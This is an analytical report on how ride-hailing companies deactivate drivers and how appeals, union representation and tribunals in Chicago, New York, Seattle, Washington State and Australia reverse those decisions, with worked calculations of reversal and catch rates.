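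Josh Gold, a policy director at Uber, told New York's city council in September 2024 that the company resolves 95% of disputed cases within 72 hours (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Josh Gold, Senior Director of Public Policy & Communications*, 2024). Speed matters to people with no income, but the figure doesn't show whether appeals correct wrongful deactivations, because a company could resolve every case within 72 hours by refusing every appeal.

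### A valid licence and a failed appeal

*Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes one such refusal in Chicago. The driver, Aiesha Knowles (who shares a surname with one of the reporters), is a single mother who drove while her child was at school. Uber deactivated her account early in 2026 for "fake documentation". The document was a temporary driver's licence she had downloaded from the website of the Illinois Secretary of State, which issues the state's licences. She submitted it twice, and Uber rejected it both times.

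She then phoned Uber about eight times. The first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged the licence and that they would send it to someone for review. Uber would not let her show the licence in person, so she appealed electronically. Uber told her to expect an answer in 24 to 72 hours, then rejected the appeal. Her permanent licence had arrived by the time the story ran, but it had not helped. She had been unable to pay for her car since January.

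Within days of an inquiry from the television station ABC7, Uber restored the account and apologised. It also paid her estimated earnings for the three months she had lost. The company said that a human, not AI, had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". It added that some of its reviews incorporate AI, but humans carry out all fraud reviews.

Uber's explanation and the phone representatives' can both be true, since software may have raised the flag and a person confirmed it. But Uber's explanation leaves out the appeal. If a person evaluates every appeal, as the company promises, then a person also looked at this one and refused it. Blaming a human for the original decision makes the appeal look worse, because another human should have been able to spot that kind of mistake.

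One possible reason is Uber's rule that drivers must submit original documents, not copies or screenshots. A licence that the state issues as a download has no original in the usual sense. Two reviewers who applied the rule literally would both reject it, however carefully they looked. This is a guess, as Uber has not explained the error in detail, but if it is right, the appeal failed because it repeated the same test. Uber said it was reviewing the case and would make appropriate changes.

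ABC7 Chicago then sent Uber the cases of Moises Butron and Valorie Maloney, whose genuine licences Uber had also treated as fraudulent, and several more. Uber reinstated most of the drivers in those additional cases. That is a high reversal rate for a small group of people who happened to contact a reporter, and it suggests that Uber could decide these cases correctly once it had a reason to look again.

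### What Chicago's records count

Knowles and Green found that alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for a growing share of the deactivations that companies registered with the city of Chicago, rising from just under 20% in 2024 to almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026. The records do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones. More drivers may be submitting forgeries, or Uber and Lyft may have made their checks stricter. The share could also have risen because other grounds became less common, although the reporters describe document-fraud deactivations as rising. Lori Simmons of the Chicago Gig Alliance, a drivers' group, said that the disputes it sees most often concern insurance cards.

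The most widely quoted figures on reinstatement come from city records in Chicago, where drivers need a chauffeur licence from the city to work for any ride-hailing app. The city suspends that licence as soon as one company deactivates the driver. Journalists at DePaul University obtained the records and reported, through NBC Chicago, that 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way between 2019 and 2024. The city reinstated 3.7% of those licences, or about 760.

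A later count found a very similar share. In *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, Walk-Morris (2026) reports that under 4% of more than 30,000 drivers were reinstated. The version of the story on POWER Orlando's site gives about 3.5% for January 2019 to 20 July 2026. That period overlaps with the earlier count's by six years, so most of the drivers are the same and the later figure provides little independent confirmation.

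If both counts come from the same records, the platforms removed at least 9,300 Chicago drivers in roughly the 19 months after 2024, or about 6,000 a year. Document fraud, at 32% of removals, would account for roughly 1,900 of them in 2025. Even if only one in 20 of those were a mistake, nearly 100 people a year would be in Aiesha Knowles's position.

The 3.7% can't be read as the success rate of appeals, because the 20,659 include drivers who never appealed and drivers whom the companies had good reason to remove, and not all the reinstatements came from successful appeals. Ceresa Cohran lost access to Uber in April 2024 and needed three weeks to find out that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. Lyft deactivated her soon afterwards, telling her that it had no information about the incident. She sued both companies and the city, settled with Uber and now drives for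 it again. Her return presumably appears in the city's records as a reinstatement, as would the returns of the drivers whom ABC7 helped, including Aiesha Knowles, whose appeal to the company had failed.

The records could also omit some corrections. If a company restores an account before it reports the deactivation, the city may never learn of the case. Published information isn't detailed enough to show how often this happens.

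### Why New York produced both 95% and 90%

In New York City, one group reports that nearly every appeal fails and another that nearly every appeal succeeds. The first finding comes from a survey of 341 deactivated drivers, published in October 2025. According to Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which organises taxi and app drivers, collected the responses, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, analysed them. Of the 154 respondents who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated, so about eight had been reinstated. Of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft, 98% were still deactivated, so about two had been reinstated.

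The survey sampled deactivated drivers, and those who had won an appeal and gone back to work had less reason to respond. This can greatly overstate how often appeals fail. Suppose 1,000 drivers appeal and the company reinstates 900. A survey that reaches 95 of the 100 who are still locked out, but only five of the 900 who returned, would show that 95% of appeals failed. New York's numbers are probably far less extreme, but the survey alone can't rule that out. Khafagy also notes that some of the 154 had used the Independent Drivers Guild's appeals process instead of contacting Uber directly, so the 95% figure does not measure Uber's internal appeals alone.

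The answers about notice are more useful because they concern what a driver would need to appeal. Among drivers removed over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said nobody had told them when the incident took place. A driver who doesn't know the date can't find the right dashcam clip. Since June 2025, Uber has shown drivers a banner when a complaint arrives, and the example Wishnia gives includes a date. Uber says it withholds other details so that the driver can't identify the rider. Lyft opposes making complainants testify at hearings, arguing that victims would have to relive a crime or see the driver stay on the platform. These are serious reasons, but they apply to rider complaints, not to document disputes such as a rejected insurance card.

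Both companies rejected the survey. Lyft said its findings "aren't representative" of drivers in the city, which is a fair criticism of the percentages. Uber replied that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers had been permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025, mostly because of fraud and safety incidents. That figure shows how often Uber deactivates drivers, which the survey did not try to measure. A company that removes very few drivers could still be wrong about many of them and refuse their appeals.

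The optimistic figure comes from the Independent Drivers Guild, an affiliate of the Machinists union that receives some of its funding from Uber and represents drivers in the appeals process it set up with the company. The Guild's president, Brendan Sexton, said that this process had reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in 2024, "90% of all cases opened", which implies about 4,400 cases. The Guild also claims to have won reinstatement for every driver whose case went to arbitration.

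Uber told Wishnia that it could not confirm the 4,000, and that the Guild submits cases of drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. More importantly, a Guild spokesperson said that drivers often lose their accounts "permanently" over a late vehicle inspection or missing licensing papers, and can return once they have fixed the problem. The Guild helps these drivers, but the company was right to stop a driver with no valid inspection, so letting the driver back in afterwards does not correct a mistake.

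A rough calculation suggests that such cases, or old ones, make up most of the Guild's total. Gold testified in September 2024 that Uber had permanently deactivated about 1% of its New York drivers so far that year. Wishnia estimates that the city has around 80,000 active ride-hailing drivers, so 1% is about 800 people, or perhaps 1,100 over a full year. If Lyft removed as many, the two companies would have permanently deactivated about 2,200 drivers in 2024. The Guild says it reinstated nearly twice that number. Unless Gold's figure was badly wrong, at least 1,800 of the Guild's successes must have involved something other than permanent deactivations from that year.

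The 95% and 90% figures are compatible because the alliance heard largely from people whose appeals had failed, while the Guild counted cases that it had chosen to open, many of them fixable by sending in a form. Each organisation also had a stake in the result. The alliance was campaigning for a just-cause bill, and the Guild opposed it, arguing that it would undermine the Guild's own process. The city later adopted the bill as Local Law 52, but a court has since blocked it, as Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports.

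### The California and national surveys

California's main survey, *Fired by An App* (2023), covered a broader group, 810 people who had driven for Uber or Lyft in the previous four years, whether or not they had lost an account. Rideshare Drivers United wrote it with the Asian Law Caucus, a legal organisation. Respondents answered online in English, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic between April and July 2022. Two thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently.

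The two-thirds figure is not a reliable estimate for all Californian drivers. Rideshare Drivers United, which campaigns against deactivations, sent the survey to its own members and their networks and advertised it on Facebook. The group acknowledges that respondents may have been more inclined to take part because they wanted to document a deactivation. The figure also covers several years and includes short blocks. One driver described being blocked for 36 hours after a passenger reported them for driving under the influence.

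The survey found that 10% of Uber drivers and 10% of Lyft drivers had appealed successfully. These percentages appear to be shares of all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed. At Uber, another 9% had appealed and received no response, and 9% had received a response but felt that the company had not seriously considered their case. If these three groups don't overlap and include everyone who appealed, about 36% of Uber appeals succeeded (10 out of 28), and the same method gives about 45% for Lyft. The true rates are probably lower, because the three groups leave out anyone who got a fair hearing and still lost. Many of the successes may also have concerned temporary blocks. Even so, the survey's 10% is compatible with a much higher success rate among drivers who appealed than the New York survey suggests.

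In the survey, 40% of deactivated Uber drivers and 16% of deactivated Lyft drivers said the company had not given them enough information on how to appeal, which may help explain why many did not.

Uber and Lyft objected to this survey too. Lyft told The Root that it did not reflect the experiences of most drivers. Uber said that human representatives carry out a detailed evaluation before deactivating anyone, and that drivers can submit photo or video evidence when they appeal.

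Several drivers say they offered evidence to contest their deactivations, without success. One driver, whom the survey calls Mr Chen, returned a phone that a customer had left in his car, and the customer then accused him of blackmail. He offered dashcam footage and his messages with the customer, but lost the appeal. James Jordan, in Los Angeles County, says he offered footage and nobody accepted the offer. He learned the reason for his deactivation only by going to small claims court. Mirwais Noory told CalMatters that he tried to show Uber dashcam video in 2024, also without success. All three accounts come from the drivers and reached the public through the same drivers' group, so they don't show how often this happens. Uber could respond to them fairly easily, since its systems presumably record whether a reviewer opened an uploaded file.

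*Driven Out By AI*, a national survey by Action Center on Race and the Economy, has a narrower design than California's. It collected responses from 727 drivers, all of whom had lost access to a platform in the previous five years. It can therefore describe what deactivated drivers go through, but it can't estimate how many drivers lose their accounts. The Action Center calls the appeals process "broken". It had helped launch a campaign for fairer deactivations the year before, which doesn't make the responses false but probably affected who heard about the survey.

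Lyft has a more general argument against all such findings. Kent told the Minnesota task force that every blocked driver is a lost opportunity, that recruiting replacements is expensive, and that unnecessary deactivations are "directly against" the company's business model. The argument has some merit, since a platform that removed large numbers of good drivers would have longer waiting times. But the incentive is weak in a single case. Losing one honest driver out of thousands costs Lyft little, while keeping one dangerous driver can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, and a thorough appeal takes staff time. A company acting purely in its own interest would want its removals to be right on average, but might not find careful appeals worth paying for.

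### How an 80% and a 3.8% can describe similar results

Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare two places. Suppose again that platforms in one city deactivate 1,000 drivers, 200 of them wrongfully. A centre that represents drivers takes on 60 cases that look promising and gets 48 deactivations reversed, all of which were wrongful. Its reversal rate is 80% (48 of 60), while its catch rate, the share of all wrongful deactivations that it gets reversed, is 24% (48 of 200).

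A neighbouring city also has 1,000 deactivations, 200 of them wrongful. It has no centre, but it records every deactivation and finds that companies reversed 38, all wrongful. Its reversal rate is therefore 3.8% and its catch rate is 19%. The centre got only ten more drivers reinstated than this, although its published rate is about 21 times as high. In both cities, at least three quarters of the wrongly deactivated drivers were not reinstated.

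The 80% in the example matches the rate reported for appeals in Washington State, and the 3.8% is close to Chicago's. The example uses an assumed number of wrongful deactivations, but nobody knows the real number in either place. Chicago's catch rate depends almost entirely on that number. The table is based on the generous assumption that all of the roughly 760 reinstatements among 20,659 drivers corrected wrongful deactivations.

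| Assumed share of deactivations that were wrongful | Wrongful deactivations | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,033 | 74% |
| 10% | 2,066 | 37% |
| 20% | 4,132 | 18% |
| 40% | 8,264 | 9% |

What the 3.7% shows about appeals depends on how often the companies were wrong. Chicago's drivers may have had a fairly good chance of getting a mistake corrected if the companies were wrong about one driver in 20, but hardly any chance if they were wrong about two in five. Critics who cite the figure as proof that appeals don't work are assuming a high error rate, and a company that called it a sign of accurate decisions would be assuming a low one.

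### What an audit would have to include

More data on appeals would not show how often uncontested deactivations are wrong, because drivers who don't appeal differ from those who do. Some stay silent because they know the accusation is true, so the error rate might be lower than among appeals. Others never learn how to appeal, as many of the Californian respondents said. Nathaniel Hudson-Hartman, an organiser with Drivers Union Oregon, told POWER Orlando's reporter that communicating through the app is particularly hard for people who speak English as a second language.

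The only way to find the error rate is to audit a random sample of all deactivations, contested or not. Chicago would be a good place to do it, since the companies already register deactivations with the city. The city could draw 400 cases from a single year and give them to reviewers who work for neither the platforms nor a drivers' group.

If they judged 80 of the 400 deactivations wrongful, the error rate would be 20%, give or take about four percentage points. If the companies had already reversed 19 of those 80, the catch rate would be about 24%, give or take roughly nine points. This margin is wider because the catch rate is based on only 80 cases. A sample of 1,600 deactivations would halve both margins.

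Auditors would be unable to decide some cases. If a passenger says that a driver spat, the driver denies it and no recording exists, someone reading the file a year later is unlikely to find out what happened. The auditors should count such cases separately instead of guessing. For example, if they reviewed 400 deactivations and found 60 clearly wrongful and 40 impossible to decide, they would report an error rate of between 15% and 25%.

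Document cases, the fastest-growing group in Chicago, would be much easier to check. An auditor can ask an insurer whether a policy existed on a given date, or ask the Secretary of State's office whether it issued a particular licence.

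## Do outside representation and independent judges do better?

Representatives who could demand a company's records won back accounts that drivers had failed to recover through the company's own appeals, but the drivers often waited months. The fullest evidence comes from Seattle, which gave ride-hailing drivers a legal right to contest deactivations in July 2021. Washington State extended the scheme statewide in 2023 and listed accusations that drivers can't appeal. Australia relies more on independent judges than on representatives. Since February 2025, gig workers there have been able to challenge a deactivation before a national tribunal, and most do so without a representative.

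### From interview to arbitration in Seattle

Before Seattle's ordinance, a driver had to prove innocence to the company that had made the accusation. Under the ordinance, the company had to show just cause, meaning a fair and sufficient reason for the deactivation. In the United States, usually only employees with a union contract have that protection. The city also funded a Driver Resolution Center, run by the Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union, and promised that it would give drivers advice and direct legal representation in arbitration (City of Seattle, 2021).

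Nagaraj Rao and colleagues interviewed two of the union's lead organisers and a lead attorney about how a case proceeds. A driver contacts the union by phone, email or web form, or walks into its office. A field representative, who often speaks the driver's language, then spends up to an hour reconstructing what happened and collecting screenshots of messages, earnings and anything else that might help. Once the driver has signed an authorisation, the union's legal department asks the company why it deactivated the account. Most cases settle in negotiation, and the union can take the rest to arbitration. One organiser compared the aim to "a night court" that could handle large numbers of people quickly.

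According to the Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, the companies frequently cited only a "violation of community guidelines", with no date or description of an incident. The union had to press for more information, which took staff time and lengthened the cases. Its legal department had two full-time attorneys, two part-time attorneys and two paralegals to represent 479 drivers.

### The first six months

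Between July and December 2021, 2,962 drivers used the centre. The Drivers Union considered 560 deactivations unwarranted and got 140 accounts restored. That is 25% of those deactivations and 29% of the drivers it represented.

Neither percentage is a final success rate, because many cases were still open at the end of the year. The 560 also reflects the union's own assessment, and no arbitrator had ruled on most of those deactivations. The union broke down its represented drivers by the issue behind the deactivation:

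| Issue | Share of 479 represented drivers |
|---|---|
| Background check | 27.4% |
| Customer complaint | 27.4% |
| Documents | 18.2% |
| Terms of service or community guidelines | 11.1% |
| Other | 9.0% |
| Star rating | 5.6% |
| Alleged fraud | 0.6% |
| Alleged safety violation | 0.4% |
| Duplicate account | 0.2% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 0.2% |

A common background-check problem was an accident that appeared on the driving record even though the driver was not at fault. Many of the document cases came from the pandemic. Drivers who had stopped working for safety or for lack of passengers were locked out when they tried to return, and King County had effectively stopped issuing for-hire permits for four months. Appeals to Uber or Lyft could not get them permits. The union helped secure a temporary halt to permit enforcement at the airport and pushed for changes to the permit system.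 This is a rare example of oversight that addressed a cause of deactivations as well as individual cases, although the cause was a backlog at a public office and not a company's software.

Only about three of the 479 drivers are listed under "alleged fraud", but the companies may have accused more of them. A faulty document can lead to an accusation of fraud, and the union may have recorded such cases under "documents".

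### A wrong model year and an incident on a day off

One of the union's case files concerns a couple from The Gambia who bought a new 2022 car for $50,000 and planned to take turns driving it for a ride-hailing company. They uploaded the registration, insurance and inspection report. The company, unnamed in the file, replied that it had deactivated the account "for fraudulent documents".

The couple checked their papers and found that the mechanic who inspected the car had wrongly entered the model year as 2021. The mechanic, whom both the city and the company had approved, apologised and issued a corrected report. The couple uploaded it and explained the mistake through the company's internal appeal. The company answered that it had carefully reviewed the account, did not tolerate fraudulent behaviour and had made its final decision.

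Uber and Lyft both say new information can overturn a deactivation. A corrected inspection report is about as clear an example as a driver could supply, but the internal appeal still upheld the fraud accusation. The husband then contacted the union, whose representative documented the error and raised it informally with the company. The company restored the account and apologised.

The file records no important evidence beyond what the couple had already submitted. The representative could take the case to someone outside the ordinary appeals queue and, if that person refused, to arbitration, where the company would have had to defend calling a mechanic's slip fraud. The file doesn't show whether the new reviewer or the prospect of arbitration made the difference, but the couple had neither when they appealed alone.

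In another case, a driver from Afghanistan who had worked for both companies since 2015 lost an account without notice or explanation and got no clear answer from the company. The union's attorneys learned that the company had relied on a driving incident on a specific midweek date. With that date and a representative's help, the driver could document having worked only at weekends. The union challenged the deactivation and won.

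This driver had a complete defence from the beginning but could not use it without knowing the date of the alleged incident. The company presumably had the same evidence in its trip records, so a reviewer who checked the allegation against them could have found the mistake in minutes without hearing from the driver.

In a third file, the stated reason was wrong. A driver from Somalia spent five months trying to get an explanation and eventually heard that customers had complained. The union requested the company's information and found that the real cause was a problem with a document. Evidence of good conduct towards passengers would not have helped the driver, because the deactivation was not based on the complaints.

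These cases show that errors could remain uncorrected after a company's appeal process or months of contact with its support staff, even when the facts were simple. The union chose the cases for a report to the city that funded it, so they can't show how common such errors were.

### What 1,420 cases showed

The largest study of the scheme is *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023). The University of Washington researchers analysed cases that the centre handled from July 2021 to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers by telephone and held focus groups with 16. The university and New America, a think tank, paid for the study. The union helped recruit drivers but provided no funding.

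Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, reports that the researchers reviewed 1,420 cases and that about 80% of the drivers who received the union's help got their accounts back. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite the same figure for Washington State and specify that it applies to drivers who qualified for representation. It is therefore a reversal rate for a selected group, not the share of all deactivations that were wrongful.

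More than half of the cases involved what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scanned copy submitted in place of an original, or a false finding in an automated background check. Only some of these were mistakes by the company. A platform that blocks a driver with an expired licence is following the law, and the driver can return after renewing it, but a driver whose background check contains someone else's conviction should never have lost the account.

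Paperwork alone can't explain the 80%, however. About 44% of the cases concerned the safety of passengers or vehicles, including passenger complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry service animals. Assuming the 80% applies to the whole group, at least 24 of every 100 cases were safety cases that ended in reactivation, even if the other 56 were all minor and all ended in reactivation too. That is about 55% of the safety cases.

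The drivers who returned had been locked out for a median of 111 days. Some of that time probably passed before they found the centre. These long waits also help explain why the union had restored only 140 accounts by the end of 2021, since a driver deactivated after 11 September who waited 111 days would not have been back by New Year.

Some drivers waited much longer. Uber deactivated Anwar Abdella, a full-time driver for nearly ten years, in September 2022. By his account, two drunk passengers had attacked him after he stopped to let one of them vomit outside the car. He drove off and left them at the roadside, and they called the police. The police soon dropped the case, finding him not at fault, but Uber did not answer his messages. He told Yoon-Hendricks that Uber finally responded in March 2023, with the centre's help, and restored his account in August. He then had to wait for the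 company to process updated documents before he could drive.

Drivers seem to have found representatives easier to reach than the companies. In the survey reported in the Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023), 80% of drivers said they could reach a helpful representative at the centre. Of those drivers, only 23% strongly agreed that they could work with Uber and Lyft to resolve an unjust termination. The questions differ, so the gap between the percentages does not measure how much more helpful the union was. Language may be part of the explanation, as 83% of the surveyed drivers did not speak English as their first language.

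### The finding on race and Lyft's objection

The researchers found that companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back through the centre. They took this to mean that companies deactivated drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved.

The reasoning is plausible, because if a company removes one group on weaker grounds, more of that group's deactivations should be overturned on review. But Lyft objected that the study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. This criticism has some force, because the companies' own appeals could have affected which drivers came to the centre.

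Suppose the companies deactivate 100 white drivers and 100 drivers of colour, and each group has 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones. The white drivers, more of whom speak fluent English, resolve 30 of their easy cases through the app, while the drivers of colour resolve 15. Everyone else goes to the centre, which wins every easy case and half of the hard ones. It would win 50 of 70 cases for white drivers, or 71%, and 65 of 85 for drivers of colour, or 76%. The centre's win rates would differ by race even though the companies' original decisions had treated the groups identically.

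Lyft's objection therefore weakens the inference about the original deactivations. The concern about race remains, because drivers of colour in this example would still be treated worse in the companies' appeals. The researchers also heard evidence of bias at an earlier stage. Many drivers in the focus groups described deactivations over complaints that were fabricated, retaliatory or motivated by race, though a sample of 16 people is too small to show how often this happens.

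Uber answered that its evaluation process was rigorous and "controlled by humans", and that safety regulations forced it to restrict drivers whose documents were not in order. Uber is right about expired licences, but its description of the process does not explain why so many of the decisions changed once a union asked about them.

### What 111 days cost

The union calculates back pay by dividing the driver's earnings from the preceding 12 weeks by 84 days and multiplying the result by the number of days the driver was locked out. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 12 weeks averaged $100 a day. For a 111-day lockout, the company would owe $11,100 before interest.

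Dividing by all 84 days, including days off, makes sense because the formula also counts every day of the lockout. But it gives too little to drivers who started recently. A driver who began six weeks before the deactivation and earned $100 a day would have earned only $4,200 in that period. The daily rate would be $50 and the award $5,550, half of what the driver had probably lost.

The formula also depends on records that a deactivated driver may be unable to open. The union normally photographed the weekly earnings screens on a driver's phone, which was impossible if the company had locked the driver out of the app completely. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare to handle this work. If the company neither supplies the earnings nor accepts the union's evidence of them, the formula uses $200 a day, or $22,200 for 111 days. A company therefore has more reason to produce the records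 of a driver who made $100 a day than those of a driver who made $300.

Actual payments appear to have been much lower than the formula suggests. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that the union's appeals had reactivated more than 1,400 drivers and recovered about $3.5 million. That averages around $2,500 per reactivated driver, or 25 days' pay at $100 a day. Many of these drivers presumably worked part-time, and a company owes nothing for weeks when a driver had no valid licence. Others may have given up part of a claim to get back to work sooner. A driver with rent due could reasonably prefer immediate reactivation to waiting for an arbitration hearing over $11,100. Settlements often restored the account without replacing most of the income that a full-time driver would have lost.

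### Washington State's replacement

A state law that Uber, Lyft and the union had all supported replaced Seattle's scheme on 31 December 2022. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.300 Transportation network companies* keeps the driver centre and sets deadlines. When the centre asks about a deactivation, the company has 30 days to explain it and provide the information it may have relied on. The company can redact personal details and withhold confidential or proprietary communications. If the driver contests the explanation, the two sides have another 30 days to resolve the matter informally.

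After that, the case can go to a panel that includes a neutral third party both sides have accepted. The panel applies the just-cause standard and can make binding decisions and award back pay. A driver or company may choose private arbitration instead, but the company must still offer to have the case judged by the same standard.

To keep the representative independent, the statute also bars ride-hailing companies from funding or controlling the centre's administration. Since July 2024 the centre's money has come from a fee on each trip, initially 15 cents, which the companies collect from passengers and pass on. The Independent Drivers Guild in New York, by contrast, gets some of its money from Uber.

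Uber was the first company to reach an agreement with the centre under the new law. It covers about 35,000 drivers, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023). The agreement gives Uber only two weeks to answer a request for information, but with the 30 days for informal talks, a dispute could still take 44 days before the formal process begins. That would be much shorter than 111 days, but a driver who makes $100 a day would have lost $4,400 by then.

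### The accusations that drivers can't appeal

Besides allegations of assault and harassment, the state process excludes allegations of discrimination and of "willful or knowing" fraud. The company and the centre can agree on further exclusions. The department's account of the Uber agreement lists fraud without the words "willful or knowing". It also lists driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, which the Washington State Legislature excludes only during an active investigation lasting no more than ten business days.

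The exclusions could have affected the couple with the wrong model year, whose deactivation notice accused them of submitting fraudulent documents. Under the state rules, their representative could argue that the company had alleged a false entry rather than knowing fraud. But if the company insisted it was alleging fraud, the couple might never reach the panel that could decide whether any fraud had occurred.

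In the first six months of Seattle's centre, about 14% of the drivers it represented faced an allegation of egregious misconduct, and 3% faced one of a sexual or violent nature. Some of those cases would now fall outside the state process. A case like Abdella's could too, if the passengers who attacked a driver told the company that the driver had assaulted them.

Assault and harassment cases can reasonably be treated differently, because a complainant may not want to face the driver at a hearing and a company may fear having to reinstate a dangerous driver when the evidence is thin. Those reasons hardly apply to disputes over an inspection report or a licence, where no passenger has to testify and a call to the mechanic or the licensing office can often settle the matter. The statute already lets a company withhold proprietary communications, which it may want to do to protect its methods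 for detecting fraud.

The fraud exclusion matters a great deal for overseeing software, because fraud is the accusation that most often begins with an automated flag. If document fraud made up just over 41% of cases in Washington, as it did in Chicago in early 2026, and companies treated all of those cases as wilful fraud, two in five deactivated drivers would have no right to an independent decision under this process.

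### How an Australian claim works

Under Australian law, by contrast, serious misconduct makes a deactivation fair, but the company must prove the misconduct happened. An accusation alone does not prevent the worker from bringing a claim.

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, explained the rules in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a case against an Uber company and the first of these claims to reach a hearing. The law covers "employee-like" workers, who are contractors that meet at least two conditions such as low bargaining power, little authority over how they do the work, or pay no better than a comparable employee's. To bring a claim, a worker must have used the platform regularly for at least six months, must earn less than a set threshold, and must normally file within 21 days of the deactivation.

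The Commission then considers whether the company followed the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code. The code requires the company to send a preliminary notice before it closes an account and to let the worker respond. If the worker asks for a discussion, the company must make a representative available within a reasonable time. A deactivation that complies with the code is not unfair.

If the company has not followed the code, the Commission examines the reason for the deactivation. The company must show that the alleged conduct probably occurred, and a reasonable belief that it did is not enough. This test is much more demanding than asking whether a reviewer had grounds for suspicion. Workers also do not have to find new evidence to disprove an accusation that the company never proved.

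Short suspensions get more lenient treatment. A company can suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it reasonably believes, for example, that the worker has committed fraud or endangered someone. Software could presumably still trigger such a suspension, as long as the company had reasonable grounds for it.

### The first Australian decisions

Mohammad Shareef Hotak had driven for Uber in Adelaide since 2020. Late on 24 March 2025, he picked up three passengers, one of whom later reported that he had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon. He said he had told the passengers to stop using drugs in the car and get out, and that they then hit him from behind. He called the emergency number at once and reported the incident at a police station.

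Uber suspended Hotak, took further details by phone and sent a preliminary notice, which he answered the same day. On 8 April Uber made the deactivation final. He filed a claim the next day and, with the Transport Workers' Union, filed a new one two weeks later. On 19 May, shortly before its formal response to the Commission, Uber restored his account.

Uber then argued that the Commission had nothing left to remedy. The Commission disagreed in September 2025, because a company could otherwise reinstate a worker at the last moment and avoid paying for the lost weeks. It warned against encouraging "tactical reinstatements to avoid scrutiny or accountability". It ordered Uber to restore Hotak's lost pay and to treat the lockout as time worked, so that he would not have to spend another six months regaining legal protection.

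The case barely tested the evidence about the bat. Uber called no witnesses, did not cross-examine Hotak, and accepted that it could not show that the deactivation had been fair, so the Commission accepted his account. The sequence is still informative because Uber had read Hotak's version and rejected it on 8 April, then reversed itself six weeks later, once a tribunal was involved. The agreed facts include no new evidence in between.

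Something similar happened to Tanzeel Ur Rehman, whose account Uber closed on 15 December 2025 after he supposedly failed a background check. In the Fair Work Commission's *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Uber did not defend the fairness of the deactivation. It had restored the account on 20 February, promised to treat the missing weeks as time worked, and offered A$5,500 if Rehman signed a settlement and withdrew his case. He appeared without a lawyer and asked for A$15,000.

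Much of the difference came from the choice of weeks to average. Uber used six months of earnings, which gave A$504.87 a week. Rehman had been working more before the deactivation, so the Commission used the last 12 weeks, which gave A$747.05. It ordered Uber to pay A$7,096.96 to cover nine and a half weeks. Uber's six-month average would have produced about A$4,800.

Australia's calculation can be less generous than the one the Seattle union described. The Commission deducts what the worker earned from work that replaced the lost driving and what the worker saved on expenses such as fuel. It made neither deduction in Rehman's case, where the driver had found no other paid work and Uber did not bring up expenses. For a driver who took $100 a day in fares and spent $30 a day on running the car, deducting expenses would reduce the payment for 111 days from $11,100 to $7,770.

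The Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) contains a rare record of what an internal reviewer said to a worker. In July 2025, a customer reported that Khan, an Uber Eats courier, had asked whether she was alone and requested her Snapchat details. Uber had warned him the previous year, after another customer accused him of offering money for a kiss.

A member of Uber's safety team phoned Khan about the new complaint, and Khan asked which delivery it concerned. The caller gave the date but would not identify the delivery or say whether the customer was a woman. Khan guessed, describing an angry customer who seemed drunk and repeatedly calling the customer "he". The complaint came from a woman, so Khan was probably defending himself over the wrong delivery. Uber restored the account with a warning, suspended it again later the same day, and closed it on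 29 July. The Commission found that Uber had not followed the code and that the deactivation was unfair. It ordered Uber to reactivate the account and compensate Khan for lost pay.

In Amsterdam, an undisputed interview with driver 3 was enough to make human intervention plausible. Khan's interview seems to meet that test too, since a person listened, took notes and promised to consider the answer. But Khan did not know which delivery to discuss. Uber had a reason to withhold the details, because naming a late-night delivery could expose the complainant to retaliation. Without those details, though, Khan could not give a relevant answer, so the interview could hardly correct a mistake.

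The Commission also ordered Uber to reactivate a driver in *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), after finding that the company had not complied with the code. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), where the parties disputed whether there had been serious misconduct, it ordered reactivation and back pay for lost earnings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia Fair Work Ombudsman finds Uber's notices prior to workers' deactivation vague*, whose title misnames the tribunal, describes a case about alleged discrimination by a driver. Uber said that it had reviewed an earlier complaint but gave the Commission no evidence of what the review involved. The Amsterdam appeal court had encountered the same lack of evidence in 2023.

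The published decisions can't provide a reliable success rate because they leave out most disputes. The Commission's file numbers run from 38 for Hotak's first claim in April 2025 to 384 for Rehman's on 30 December. If it numbers claims in order, workers filed almost 400 that year, and only a handful led to the decisions described here. Many of the others may have settled or lapsed. The TWU (2025), Hotak's union, says it had also pushed outside the Commission for dozens of workers to be reactivated. Much of the effect of Australia's tribunal, like that of Seattle's arbitration, may come from giving companies a reason to reconsider before a hearing.

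Some workers have lost. A courier who had delivered for Uber Eats since 2018 argued that three complaints about his driving were biased, but the Commission found that Uber had complied with the code and dismissed his claim, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant*, a case summary on a workplace-law website. In another Fair Work Mate summary (2026), a driver started on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026, five days short of the six months he needed for the Commission to consider whether Uber had been right.

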